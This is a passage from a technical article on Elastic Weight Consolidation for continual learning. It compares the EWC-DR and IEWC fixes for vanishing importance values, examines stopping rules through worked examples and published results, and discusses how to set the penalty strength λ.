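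Lim and See used the batched form of the empirical Fisher, which shrinks with the error. They could have used the Fisher information itself, because their network predicts numbers with a squared-error loss. For that loss, the Fisher information does not depend on the error, so it need not vanish when the network fits its data.

### A flat spot is not a safe one

Small importance values are correct only for small changes to the weights. Even if the loss on an old example hardly changes when the weights move slightly, it may rise when they move further.

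At a confidence of 0.99, the logit is about 4.6 and the loss is 0.01. If training on task B lowers the logit by 6, to −1.4, the confidence falls to about 0.20 and the loss rises to 1.62. The quadratic approximation adds ½ × 0.0099 × 6² = 0.18 to the original loss, predicting a loss of only 0.19. With the empirical Fisher in place of the curvature, the prediction is 0.012.

The loss is nearly flat where the network is confident and correct, but steepens as the logit falls. Curvature measured in the flat region gives no information about how steep the loss is outside it. A more exact estimator would not help, because the Fisher information already equals the true curvature in this model.

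The same formula gives the penalty for lowering an answer's logit to zero, where both answers are equally likely. This penalty measures how well EWC protects the answer. With λ = 1 and the Fisher information, it is 0.02 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.22 at 0.9, 0.10 at 0.99 and 0.02 again at 0.999. It peaks at a confidence of about 0.92, or about 0.78 with the empirical Fisher. Past that point, more training makes the answer easier to undo. Stopping at the peak is not a practical rule, however, because a real network reaches a different confidence on every example.

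### Averaging over training

Chaudhry and colleagues described how EWC's importance values can vanish in their 2018 *Riemannian Walk* paper, though *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* presents this as a new finding in 2026. They noted that near-zero gradients at a minimum make EWC's penalty negligible, and that this is most likely for the first task or when λ is small. On later tasks with a strong penalty, training stops at a compromise between the old and new tasks, where the new task's own gradient has not vanished.

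Their remedy, EWC++, updates the importance values throughout training:

importance ← α × (importance from the current batch) + (1 − α) × importance

A smaller α gives more influence to earlier batches, processed before the gradients vanished. "Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning" treats this as a partial solution and adds a score that each weight accumulates throughout training. The score divides the drop in loss by how far the network's output probabilities moved. The combined method is called RWalk.

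The A-GEM paper's single-pass comparison also included RWalk, which reached 85.7% on permuted MNIST, 17 points more than EWC, but only 40.9% on split CIFAR-100, slightly less than training with no protection. Averaging over training may therefore help when there are thousands of steps to average over, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the moving average from that of the added score.

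### Reversing the logits: EWC-DR

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* changes one line of the importance calculation. After training on the old task, its method, EWC-DR, puts a minus sign in front of every logit before converting the logits to probabilities:

reversed probability of class k = e^(−z_k) / Σⱼ e^(−z_j)

It then computes the loss for the dataset's labels and squares the gradients as usual. It uses the reversed probabilities only to measure importance, and the normal ones for training and prediction.

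The reversal turns a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one, which has a large gradient. With two labels, it changes the probability of the correct label from p to 1 − p, so the squared gradient becomes p² × (∂z/∂θ)² instead of (1 − p)² × (∂z/∂θ)². At p = 0.99, the factor multiplying (∂z/∂θ)² is 0.98 instead of 0.0001. In this two-label case, the result is the same as the empirical Fisher with every label flipped.

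The paper compares importance values in the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-100, using the training images of a single class. The table gives the total importance of the weights leading to each of five outputs.

| Method | Correct class | The four other classes |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.219 | 0.003 to 0.136 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 25.48 | 8.53 to 18.08 |
| EWC-DR | 41.38 | 2.51 to 11.12 |

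EWC-DR's value for the correct class is about 190 times EWC's, but much of the difference is scale. The correct class has 56% of the five-class total under EWC and 62% under EWC-DR, so for these images a larger λ would bring the two methods fairly close. A stronger reason for switching to EWC-DR is the imbalance between well-learned and badly learned examples, which totals for one class don't show.

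Part of EWC-DR's advantage may come from avoiding cancellation between gradients in a batch, rather than from its treatment of confident answers. The published pseudocode and PyCIL, the library the experiments build on, both combine gradients over a batch before squaring them. Unlike ordinary gradients at the end of training, reversed gradients need not cancel when combined, because the anchor is not a minimum of the reversed loss.

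EWC-DR assumes that the network classifies by converting logits to probabilities and that it gets most old examples right. How much the wrong classes contribute depends on their logits, though the paper argues that they contribute little. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and two others have 0 and −5. The reversed probabilities are then about 0.00005, 0.007 and 0.993, so the squared gradient is close to 1 for both the correct class and the least likely one. Reversal can therefore give unnecessary protection to classes with very negative logits, which is the paper's own criticism of Memory Aware Synapses. The effect is small when many wrong classes have similar logits, because each gets only a little of the reversed probability.

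### Normalising each example's gradient: IEWC

Wiest interprets EWC as penalising the change in loss on old examples. His method, Improved EWC (IEWC), uses a different penalty. For any old example, many different network outputs give the same loss, and together they form a surface, like a contour line on a map. IEWC penalises how far the output moves from this surface. It therefore still penalises a large move where the loss is nearly flat, even though the loss hardly changes.

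For small moves, this distance is the change in loss divided by the steepness of the loss. IEWC therefore divides each example's squared gradient by the squared steepness before averaging:

importance = average of g² / (‖r‖² + τ)

Here g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weight, and ‖r‖ is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs. The small number τ, called damping, keeps the division stable. In his main test, Wiest set τ to a hundredth of the task's median ‖r‖².

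In the two-label network, ‖r‖² is (1 − p)². Without damping, this cancels the same factor in g² and leaves (∂z/∂θ)² at every level of confidence. For a network that predicts a single number f with squared-error loss, the same cancellation leaves (∂f/∂θ)². This is the Fisher information, so IEWC here gives the quantity that EWC's original derivation requires.

The next table gives the factor in front of (∂z/∂θ)² under both repairs. The IEWC factors are based on an assumed median confidence of 0.99, which makes τ one millionth.

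| Confidence | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With damping, importance again shrinks toward zero for examples that the network fits far better than the median. But if the network improves equally on all examples, τ shrinks along with ‖r‖² and the importance values stay the same. At a perfect fit, the formula without damping would be 0/0. Wiest gives such examples zero importance, so a task on which the network fits every example perfectly gets no protection.

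IEWC also limits the influence of wrong labels. In the experiment with 5% flipped labels, the flipped examples accounted for 5% of the total importance under IEWC and 78% under the empirical Fisher.

### The ImageNet-R test

Wiest's main test used ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes of object, divided into ten tasks of 20 classes each. He started from a pretrained image network and trained only small matrices added to it, making two passes through each task's data. He measured importance on 128 examples per task, chose λ using separate validation images and repeated the test with ten class orders.

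| Importance values | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.1% | 70.2 |
| Empirical Fisher (EWC) | 64.2% | 28.4 |
| Fisher information, one sampled label | 64.8% | 27.6 |
| IEWC | 66.2% | 25.7 |
| All tasks together | 82.0% | – |

IEWC beat EWC by 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). This is good evidence of a modest improvement, because Wiest fixed the procedure before looking at the test results and changed only the normalisation. However, EWC and IEWC both did best on the validation images at λ = 1, the largest of the five values he allowed, so a wider search might have changed the gap.

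On three language tasks, IEWC scored 0.1 points lower than EWC, with an interval from −1.5 to 1.3. EWC scored almost the same as no protection on these tasks, so its penalty had little effect that normalisation could improve.

Wiest objects that EWC-DR fixes only one case of a general problem. Importance vanishes under any loss whose gradient shrinks as the fit improves, but reversing logits, as EWC-DR does, makes sense only for classifiers. IEWC needs only a differentiable loss. Wiest also applied it to forecasting and image generation, where he reports no results for EWC-DR.

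He compared the two repairs directly in a broader study, but that evidence is weaker because he chose the settings using the same scores he reported. On ImageNet-R, IEWC reached 63.3%, EWC 59.8% and EWC-DR 56.9%. EWC-DR did worse than EWC here, but it had large gains over EWC in its own paper's class-incremental tests. The networks in those tests were trained from scratch for 180 to 200 passes per task, which should make vanishing importance much more severe than adapting a pretrained network does.

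### Whether the stopping point still matters

Both repairs make late consolidation less risky, but neither helps with early consolidation. They change the importance values but, like EWC, leave out the slope at the anchor. If training on A stops at θ = 0.5 when the minimum is at 1, all three methods centre the penalty on 0.5.

They also measure ∂z/∂θ only at the anchor, so weights leading into units that are inactive on all the old data still have zero importance. More training cannot change this unless it activates the units.

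With IEWC, the choice of when to measure importance matters less, but the user must also choose a damping value, τ. In one validation run on ImageNet-R, raising τ from a hundredth of the median to the full median improved accuracy by 2.6 points, more than IEWC's gain over EWC in the main test. With that much damping, the median example gets half its undamped importance, and better-fitted examples get less than half. It may therefore help for importance to depend partly on how well the network fits each example, although one run is weak evidence.

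Neither paper varies only the length of training on the old task, so how much the repairs reduce EWC's sensitivity to timing remains untested. For now, it is reasonable to consolidate when held-out accuracy on the old task levels off. Stopping earlier leaves a slope in the old task's loss that the penalty ignores, and training much longer mainly makes the network more confident in answers it already gets right.

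## When to stop training on the new task

Held-out examples from task A show when the network has stopped improving on A, but they are no longer available during training on task B, so nobody can check how well the network still performs A. Whether this matters depends on how well the penalty approximates the loss on the missing data.

### The case for training to the minimum

If the penalty matched A's loss exactly, EWC would need no stopping rule. B's loss plus the penalty would differ from the joint loss on both tasks only by a constant, so minimising it would also minimise the joint loss. A's loss would still rise during training, but B's loss would fall by more.

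The penalty also helps the network remember A at the end of training on B, because it makes the minimum of the loss depend on the old weights. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* points out that a model with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss always finishes training on B at the same weights, wherever it started. Without a penalty, such a model retains something of A only until that training finishes.

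The argument works in linear regression. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a sequence of noisy regression tasks that share the same true coefficients. The best penalty in this analysis is the sum of the curvature matrices of all earlier tasks, weighted by the number of examples in each. When the tasks are the same size, this is online EWC with γ = 1 and a full matrix instead of a diagonal. Training each task to the minimum of this penalised loss gives almost the same error as fitting all the data at once. If each task has fewer examples than the model has weights, fitting each task exactly without a penalty does much worse, because the model fits the noise in the latest task. Its error then never falls below a fixed level, however many tasks came before.

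In classification, the argument can fail even with the full Fisher matrix. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) proves that a penalty with this matrix prevents forgetting in linear regression if one set of weights can fit every task. It also gives a classification case where the model still forgets. The first task has two training examples at right angles to each other, so the matrix gives every direction the same importance and EWC penalizes changes in all directions equally. The analysis covers very weak penalties, with λ close to zero.

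The penalised loss may not have a minimum. If a weight has zero importance for task A, and increasing it makes the network more confident in every correct label in task B, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows.

### Damage that the penalised loss does not show

The confident two-label network from the discussion of late consolidation shows how training to the minimum can go wrong. It answers A correctly with a confidence of 0.99, which corresponds to a logit of 4.6 and an importance of 0.0099. In this example, the logit z is the only weight, λ = 1, and the loss on B is 0.05(z + 2)², which is lowest at z = −2. Training on B until the penalised loss reaches its minimum then lowers the logit from 4.6 to −1.4.

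| Logit | Loss on B | Penalty | Penalised loss | True loss on A | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (start) | 2.18 | 0 | 2.18 | 0.01 | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| −1.4 (end) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.62 | 1.64 |

The penalised loss falls throughout training, but the true total is lowest at a logit of 0.9 and then more than doubles. Once the logit drops below zero, the network gets A's example wrong. Someone without A's data can calculate only the loss on B, the penalty and their sum, and none of these shows that 0.9 was the best place to stop.

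A penalty strength λ of about 8 would have put the minimum close to 0.9. But finding that λ also requires knowing the loss on task A, so it only replaces the problem of when to stop with the problem of choosing λ.

### The rule in the original paper

In their experiment with three permutations of MNIST, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained for a fixed 20 passes per task. For the longer sequences, they allowed up to 100 passes and used early stopping. They measured the error on held-out validation images from every permutation so far. If it rose for more than five successive steps, they stopped training on that task and restored the weights with the lowest average validation error.

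The paper introduces this early-stopping rule to give the baseline, SGD with dropout, "the best possible chance". However, its list of settings includes early stopping for the whole comparison, so the EWC results probably used it too. Those results therefore do not show that EWC works when no old data is available for deciding how long to train. The three-permutation experiment is better evidence on this point because its training length was fixed in advance.

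The rule resembles an earlier one from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose results Kirkpatrick and colleagues set out to replicate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the new task until the error on the combined old and new validation sets had not improved for 100 passes. Using old data is reasonable for comparing how different networks forget, as they were doing. It is harder to justify in a test of continual learning, because a learner following the usual rules would have no validation images from earlier tasks.

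### Testing EWC without old data

In *A Comprehensive, Application-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in DNNs*, Pfülb and Gepperth (2019) tested learners under such rules, with applications such as robots and embedded devices in mind. They applied the usual limits on stored data, memory and computation. They also ruled out using old data to decide when to stop, and using data from future tasks for any purpose, including choosing the size of the network.

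The experiments used ten classes from each of nine image collections, divided into two tasks. In eight of the splits, the network learned five classes and then the other five, and in three more it learned nine and then the last one. This is class-incremental learning, the setting in which EWC is weakest.

For each method, they chose the network's size and initial learning rate using the first task alone. They then trained on the second task for ten passes and measured accuracy on test images from both tasks in two ways. "Best" is the highest accuracy at any point during those passes, and finding it requires old data. "Last" is the accuracy at the end. The table gives EWC's lowest score for each kind of split.

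| Dataset | 9+1, best | 9+1, last | 5+5, best | 5+5, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| MADBase (Arabic digits) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| NotMNIST (letters in various fonts) | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Devanagari (handwritten letters) | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
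| Fruits 360 (photographs of fruit) | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The other two collections, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, are of little use for judging forgetting, because in the 9+1 set-up the networks used with EWC reached only 44% and 30% accuracy on them even when trained on all ten classes together.

EWC protected old classes in some of the 9+1 splits. A plain network's "last" score was 0.10 or lower on every dataset, about what a network would get by assigning every image to the new class. EWC scored far higher on MNIST (0.71) and EMNIST (0.51), but its 0.09 on Devanagari was no better than the plain network's score.

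Even the "last" scores are somewhat optimistic. Pfülb and Gepperth tried several learning rates for the second task and reported results for the one that gave the highest accuracy on both tasks' test images. This choice also determined the penalty strength, λ, because they followed the code of Kirkpatrick and colleagues in setting it to 1 divided by the learning rate. A learner without old data would have to choose the learning rate without measuring accuracy on the first task.

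### Why the best moment can come before any learning

The "best" scores in the 9+1 splits are less impressive than they look, because a network that has learned nine classes perfectly but not the tenth already scores about 0.9. On Devanagari, EWC's "best" score was 0.88, and the plain network scored 0.86 without protection. Pfülb and Gepperth plot three EWC runs, two on EMNIST and one on Devanagari. In all three, accuracy peaked at about 90% at the start of training on the new class, before the network had learned it, so stopping at the peak would mean not learning the new task.

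This happens because every test image counts equally toward the score, and nine-tenths of the images belong to old classes. Suppose further training would bring the network to 80% accuracy on the nine old classes and 95% on the new one.

| | Before training on the new class | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old classes | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy on the new class | 0% | 95% |
| Accuracy over all images | 90% | 81.5% |
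| Average of the two tasks | 50% | 87.5% |

Choosing the network with the highest accuracy over all images would mean keeping the one from before training on the new task, while choosing by average accuracy across tasks would mean keeping the trained one. So even with old data available, the right stopping point depends on how much the new task matters compared with the old ones.

In the 5+5 splits, a better stopping rule would hardly have helped. EWC's "best" score was 0.57 at most, and a network that classifies only one of the two groups of classes correctly scores 0.5. At the end of training on MNIST, EWC scored 0.31 and the plain network scored 0.48. Presumably the plain network had learned the new digits and forgotten the old ones, while EWC had forgotten some of the old digits without fully learning the new ones.

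Pfülb and Gepperth suspect that EWC did better on the 9+1 splits because the new task had about a tenth as many examples as the old one. Ten passes over fewer examples also take fewer training steps, roughly 550 for one MNIST class and 2,750 for five. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, because a companion study used 2,500 steps for both kinds of split and EWC still did much better on 9+1.

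### Why the two studies disagree

The companion study, *Catastrophic forgetting* (Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues, 2019), used the same MNIST splits but compared two other procedures. The "realistic" procedure selects the network using only the first task, and stops training on the second task when accuracy on it first reaches 99% of its peak. The "prescient" procedure uses data from both tasks throughout, including to choose the network.

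The next table combines the MNIST results for EWC from both studies, again giving the lowest score over the splits.

| When training stops | Network chosen using | 9+1 | 5+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten passes | First task | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| At 99% of peak accuracy on the new task | First task | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| At peak accuracy on both tasks | First task | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Controlled with data from both tasks | Both tasks | 1.00 | 0.89 |

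On the 5+5 splits, the prescient procedure gave scores between 0.89 and 0.94, while the larger study's "best" score was 0.50. Timing cannot explain the gap, because both used old data to find the best moment to stop, and their training lengths were similar, at 2,500 steps and about 2,750. The prescient procedure probably scored higher because it also chose the network's size and learning rates for their performance on both tasks, while the larger study fixed the network and its initial learning rate before the second task.

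For the 9+1 splits, stopping early based on the new task's accuracy looks better than training for a fixed ten passes. The comparison is rough because ten passes on the new task took only about 550 steps, while the companion study allowed up to 2,500. Pfülb and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and got very similar results.

### Permuted tasks and a small old sample

Both studies also trained networks on two permuted versions of the same images, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues did with MNIST. In the larger study, Pfülb and Gepperth found no catastrophic forgetting on permuted tasks for any of these methods or datasets. On permuted MNIST, a plain network scored 0.99 both at its best and at the end, while EWC scored 1.00 and 0.98. Plain networks also solved the task almost perfectly in the companion study.

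With only two permuted tasks, it hardly matters when training stops, so a method can look safe without a stopping rule. Pfülb and Gepperth recommend caution with permuted tasks but did not test longer sequences, where Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw forgetting with plain SGD.

As a workaround for EWC, Pfülb and Gepperth suggest keeping a small sample of the old data and using it only to decide when to stop. In most of their EWC runs, accuracy declined gradually, so misjudging the best moment slightly should do little harm, though they did not test this.

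The sample could be quite small. If true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 100 random examples has a standard error of 3 points, and one from 1,000 has a standard error of about 1 point. Using the same images for each check makes changes in accuracy easier to detect than these standard errors imply. A hundred MNIST images take about 78 kB, compared with 3.8 MB for the anchor and importance values of the network in the original experiment. The bigger drawback is that EWC would then need old data, which rules out this option if the data must stay private. Where storing examples is allowed, it makes sense to consider training the network on them too.

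### Early stopping as an implicit penalty

Stopping early can protect an old task even without a penalty, because it limits how far the weights move. For example, for a single weight w, let the loss on B be ½h(w − b)², where h is the curvature and b is the best value for B. Training starts from the old value, a. Each gradient step with learning rate s multiplies the remaining distance to b by 1 − sh, so after m steps a fraction (1 − sh)ᵐ of the original distance remains.

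Now add a penalty ½k(w − a)² and train to the minimum instead. The weight then stops with a fraction k/(h + k) of the distance remaining. The two methods end at the same point if

k = h(1 − sh)ᵐ / (1 − (1 − sh)ᵐ)

Zhao and colleagues derive this condition for each direction in linear regression. With a learning rate of 0.1, stopping after m steps is equivalent to applying the following penalties.

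| Steps on B | Penalty if B's curvature is 1 | Penalty if B's curvature is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

Stopping after a few steps acts like a nearly equal penalty on movement in all directions, with a strength of roughly 1/(learning rate × steps). With more training, the implied penalty weakens, fastest in the directions where task B's loss is steepest. The penalty does not depend on which weights matter for task A.

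This makes early stopping a poor substitute for EWC's importance values. In the earlier example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 on task A, plain gradient descent on B moves both weights equally. Stopping it when the loss on A reaches 0.16 leaves a loss of 1.34 on B. EWC ends with the same loss on A but a loss of only 0.02 on B, because it mainly moves the weight that is unimportant to A.

Zhao and colleagues prove that early stopping can match any penalty of the general kind they study, but only if each direction has its own learning rate. To match the best penalty, those learning rates have to reflect how much information the earlier tasks provided about each direction, so the learner still has to store something like importance values. Zhao and colleagues also find that a new task with more examples should get more steps or higher learning rates, since it provides more information.

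With EWC, early stopping has some of the same effect as a larger λ. In the two-label example, eight steps at a learning rate of 1 bring the logit to about 0.96. Raising λ from 1 to 8 and training to the minimum gives 0.92.

Stopping early also limits how far training moves the weights that EWC leaves almost free. The curvature of the penalised loss for a weight is B's curvature plus λ times the weight's importance, and gradient descent moves slowly where this total is small. If training stops early, a weight with low importance and a shallow loss on B will therefore still be close to its old value. This helps if EWC underestimated the weight's importance, as the Breakout noise test suggests can happen, but it also limits harmless changes that B may need.

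The exact equivalence does not carry over to classification. Evron and colleagues show that early stopping and a weak penalty lead to the same solution when each task has a single example, but not in general. In one experiment, a linear classifier with two weights learned a task with one example and then a task with two. The weights ended at an angle of 163.1 degrees with the weak penalty and 166.8 degrees when training stopped at a preset loss. This small difference shows that no general rule converts a number of steps into a penalty strength.

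### Choosing a stopping rule

Stopping after a fixed number of passes is the simplest rule and requires no old data, but a number that suits one task may be wrong for the next. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that forgetting under gradient descent depends jointly on the number of examples in later tasks, the width of the network and early stopping.

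Validation on the new task adapts the training length to the task and follows the usual rules. *NADS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, shows that if validation loss is always within ε of the true loss on new-task data, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss has a true loss at most 2ε above that of the best checkpoint. The bound is 2ε because validation loss can be off by up to ε at both the chosen checkpoint and the best one. The proof doesn't cover old tasks, and forgetting may be severe by the time the new task's validation loss reaches its lowest point.

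Stopping slightly before the peak, as in the 99% rule, gives up a little accuracy on the new task to limit forgetting. A fixed accuracy target would have a similar effect, but it may become harder to reach as tasks accumulate. Li, Qi and colleagues trained networks on up to 30 tasks in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning* (2026). Under EWC, the networks' representations of images from the same class became increasingly scattered, eventually more so than in joint training. If this scattering also slows the learning of later tasks, a fixed target would also need a limit on the number of passes.

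Rules that use old data can detect forgetting directly. *When to Learn and When to Stop* (Vins, Delanois and Bazhenov, 2025) proposes "optimal stopping", which checks the average validation accuracy over all tasks after every pass. As soon as the average falls, training on the current task ends and the network returns to its previous weights. On split MNIST, over five runs, this raised the final average from about 20% to 35% but lowered accuracy on each new task.

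They did not test the rule with EWC, but they combined it with sleep replay, in which random activity partly restores old patterns in the network, and reached about 45% accuracy. Sleep replay with a fixed training length reached about 60%, although its accuracy swung widely between training and sleep phases. Stopping at the first fall may therefore end training too soon when a later step could repair the damage. The rule averages over tasks instead of images, so it avoids the bias against small new tasks seen in the 9+1 splits, but it still needs validation data from every old task.

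A guarantee about old tasks would be more useful than one about the new task. Pfülb and colleagues wanted to calculate, without old data, a limit on how long a network can train before its combined performance on the old and new tasks degrades, but they knew of no theory that could provide it. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that calculates upper limits on the error for all tasks at once. However, the method calculates these limits from the tasks' training examples and keeps some old examples for replay.

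Another option for pretrained networks is to stop changing the shared layers after a certain number of tasks. *PACE* (2026), which studies audio models and does not use EWC, estimates when to stop. On the US8K sound benchmark, accuracy was 97.1% at the chosen point but 81.4% when adaptation continued for two more tasks. On the TIMIT-2 benchmark, adapting for one more task would have raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.4%.

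### A limit on the penalty

The EWC penalty itself could also serve as a warning signal, and it needs no old data. *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates* (2023) describes it as a way to estimate the loss on past data from stored derivatives. With λ removed, the penalty ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)² estimates how much the average loss on an old example has risen. Training could stop when this estimate reaches a chosen limit.

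There is some indirect support for the idea. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use the same quadratic approximation to bound forgetting:

forgetting ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ ≤ ½ × largest curvature × (distance moved)²

On rotated and permuted MNIST, this bound correlated strongly with measured forgetting across networks trained with different learning rates, batch sizes and dropout settings. But this does not show that one limit would work for all networks, or that the bound tracks forgetting within a single run. The bound also uses the largest curvature of the full Hessian, while EWC has only a diagonal approximation. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quadratic approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far, but argue that it is reasonable near the minima of large networks.

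The two-label example shows how such a limit could fail. At the best stopping point, the estimated rise in A's loss is 0.07, but the true rise is 0.33. At the end of training, the estimate is 0.18 and the true rise is 1.61. A limit of 0.07 would stop training at the best point, but a limit of 0.2 would never stop it, and the available data give no way to choose between them.

The problem is worse if the importance values have vanished, as Lim and See found when they measured them after convergence. The penalty can then stay tiny however much the network forgets. Repairing the values with EWC-DR or IEWC would make the penalty larger, but the penalty would no longer estimate a rise in the old loss, so the limit would have to be rescaled.

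Stopping training when the penalty reaches a set limit appears to be untested. A simple test would be to record the penalty and the accuracy on old tasks after every pass through the data, choose a limit using the first few tasks, and check whether the same limit stops training at a good point on later ones.

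## Choosing how strongly to protect earlier tasks

The penalty strength λ determines how much a rise in the estimated loss on old tasks counts against an improvement on the new one. If the Bayesian derivation held exactly, it would set λ for us. With both losses averaged over examples, λ would be N_A/N_B, the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones.

This ratio can be far from 1. De Lange and colleagues ran tests on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 65,897 training images of birds and 645 of fungi. Learning fungi after birds would need a λ of about 102, and learning birds after fungi would need about 0.01. Under EWC, accuracy on birds dipped when the network learned fungi straight afterward. They saw similar dips in another task order and suspected that the network fits such a small task too closely. A λ that ignores dataset size adds to this risk, because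 an averaged loss gives 645 images as much influence as 65,897.

Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, found the same ratio by experiment for Learning without Forgetting, a method that preserves the old network's outputs instead of its weights. They weight the old outputs by the share of all examples so far that came from earlier tasks. When five new classes follow ten old ones, that share is 2/3, so the old outputs count twice as much as the new labels.

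### Why researchers tune λ

Huszár describes λ as a replacement for the sample size that gives more control over the approximation. With limited data, the Laplace approximation tends to underestimate the uncertainty in the weights, which is a reason to lower λ. However, the Fisher information underestimated the importance of some weights in the Breakout noise test, which supports raising it. No formula determines which error is larger in a given network, so researchers try several values of λ.

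The best λ also depends on the scale of the importance values Fᵢ, because the penalty multiplies the two together. If a different calculation makes every Fᵢ a hundred times smaller, λ has to be a hundred times larger to give the same penalty. This is why the batched calculation in van de Ven's comparison needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. If software leaves out the penalty's factor of ½, the best λ is half as large.

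Wiest tuned λ separately for EWC and for the two repairs to vanishing importance, EWC-DR and IEWC. The table gives the values he selected.

| Task | EWC | EWC-DR | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet-R) | 333 | 3 | 33 |
| Language | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Forecasting | 729 | – | 9 |
| Image segmentation | 0.11 | 243 | 270 |
| Image generation | 900,000 | – | 675 |

The best λ for EWC ranges from 1 to 900,000, even excluding the value for segmentation, which means little because EWC hardly improved on unprotected training there. For image generation, switching from EWC to IEWC changed the best λ by a factor of more than 1,300.

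Rescaling the importance values to an average of 1 makes λ easier to interpret, because λ is then the average strength of the penalty per weight. Wiest did this in his main test. The λ selected for EWC was 1 on ImageNet-R, the highest value he tried, and 0.0003 on the language tasks. The value for the language tasks may be mostly noise, because the penalty made little difference there, but rescaling does not give one λ that suits every problem.

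Van de Ven therefore warns against copying λ from another paper. Copying another paper's search range carries some of the same risk. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried five values from 12 to 175 on simulated control tasks, following the set-up of Schwarz and colleagues, and found that 25 worked best. But it measured importance every 10,000 steps, whereas Schwarz and colleagues measured it at the end of each task, so the same λ may give a different amount of protection.

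### The limit on step size

The penalty alone makes training diverge once ηλFᵢ exceeds 2, where η is the learning rate, and the new task's loss lowers that limit. Suppose the new task's loss for weight i is ½hᵢ(θᵢ − b)², where hᵢ is the curvature and b is the best value for the new task. The penalty is ½λFᵢ(θᵢ − a)², where a is the anchor. Their sum is lowest at

θ° = (hᵢb + λFᵢa) / (hᵢ + λFᵢ)

and its gradient is (λFᵢ + hᵢ)(θᵢ − θ°). A step of plain gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient, so

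new distance from θ° = [1 − η(λFᵢ + hᵢ)] × old distance

If η(λFᵢ + hᵢ) is below 1, the weight approaches θ° from one side. If it is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps past θ° at every step but lands closer each time. If it is above 2, the weight lands further away each time, and training diverges.

For example, let η = 0.01, hᵢ = 10 and Fᵢ = 2.

| λ | η(λFᵢ + hᵢ) | Multiplier per step | Distance after 20 steps (start = 1) |
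|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |
| 50 | 1.1 | −0.1 | almost 0 |
| 90 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 6.7 |
| 120 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3,300 |

The limit here is λ = 95. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam change its exact value, and in a real network the curvature also includes interactions between weights.

The most important weight limits how large λ can be for the whole network, which can leave other weights with little protection. Suppose another weight has the same curvature on the new task but an importance of only 0.002. At λ = 95, it still moves 98% of the way to the new task's preferred value. Holding it to half that distance would require λ = 5,000. The learning rate would then have to be below 0.0002 to keep the most important weight stable, so training would take about 50 times as many steps.

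One way round the limit is to apply the penalty exactly instead of through its gradient. After an ordinary step on the new task's loss, the weight moves to

(θᵢ + ηλFᵢa) / (1 + ηλFᵢ)

This is a weighted average of the weight's current value and the anchor, so it cannot overshoot the anchor, however large λ is. The distance from θ° shrinks by the factor (1 − ηhᵢ)/(1 + ηλFᵢ), so only the new task's curvature limits the learning rate.

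### Setting λ to 1/η

Pfülb and Gepperth attribute the rule λ = 1/η, where η is the learning rate, to the source code of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. The rule is hard to trace because the original paper came with no official code. It also does not fit the original Atari experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.00025 and a λ of 400, while the rule would give 4,000.

With λ = 1/η, the penalty moves each weight toward its anchor by a fraction Fᵢ of the remaining distance at each step, whatever the learning rate. Training is stable as long as Fᵢ + ηhᵢ stays below 2. But the rule makes the protection of old tasks depend on the learning rate, which is unrelated to those tasks. Lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises λ from 1,000 to 10,000. For the splits with five old and five new classes, the derivation would give a λ of about 1.

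### Importance that only grows

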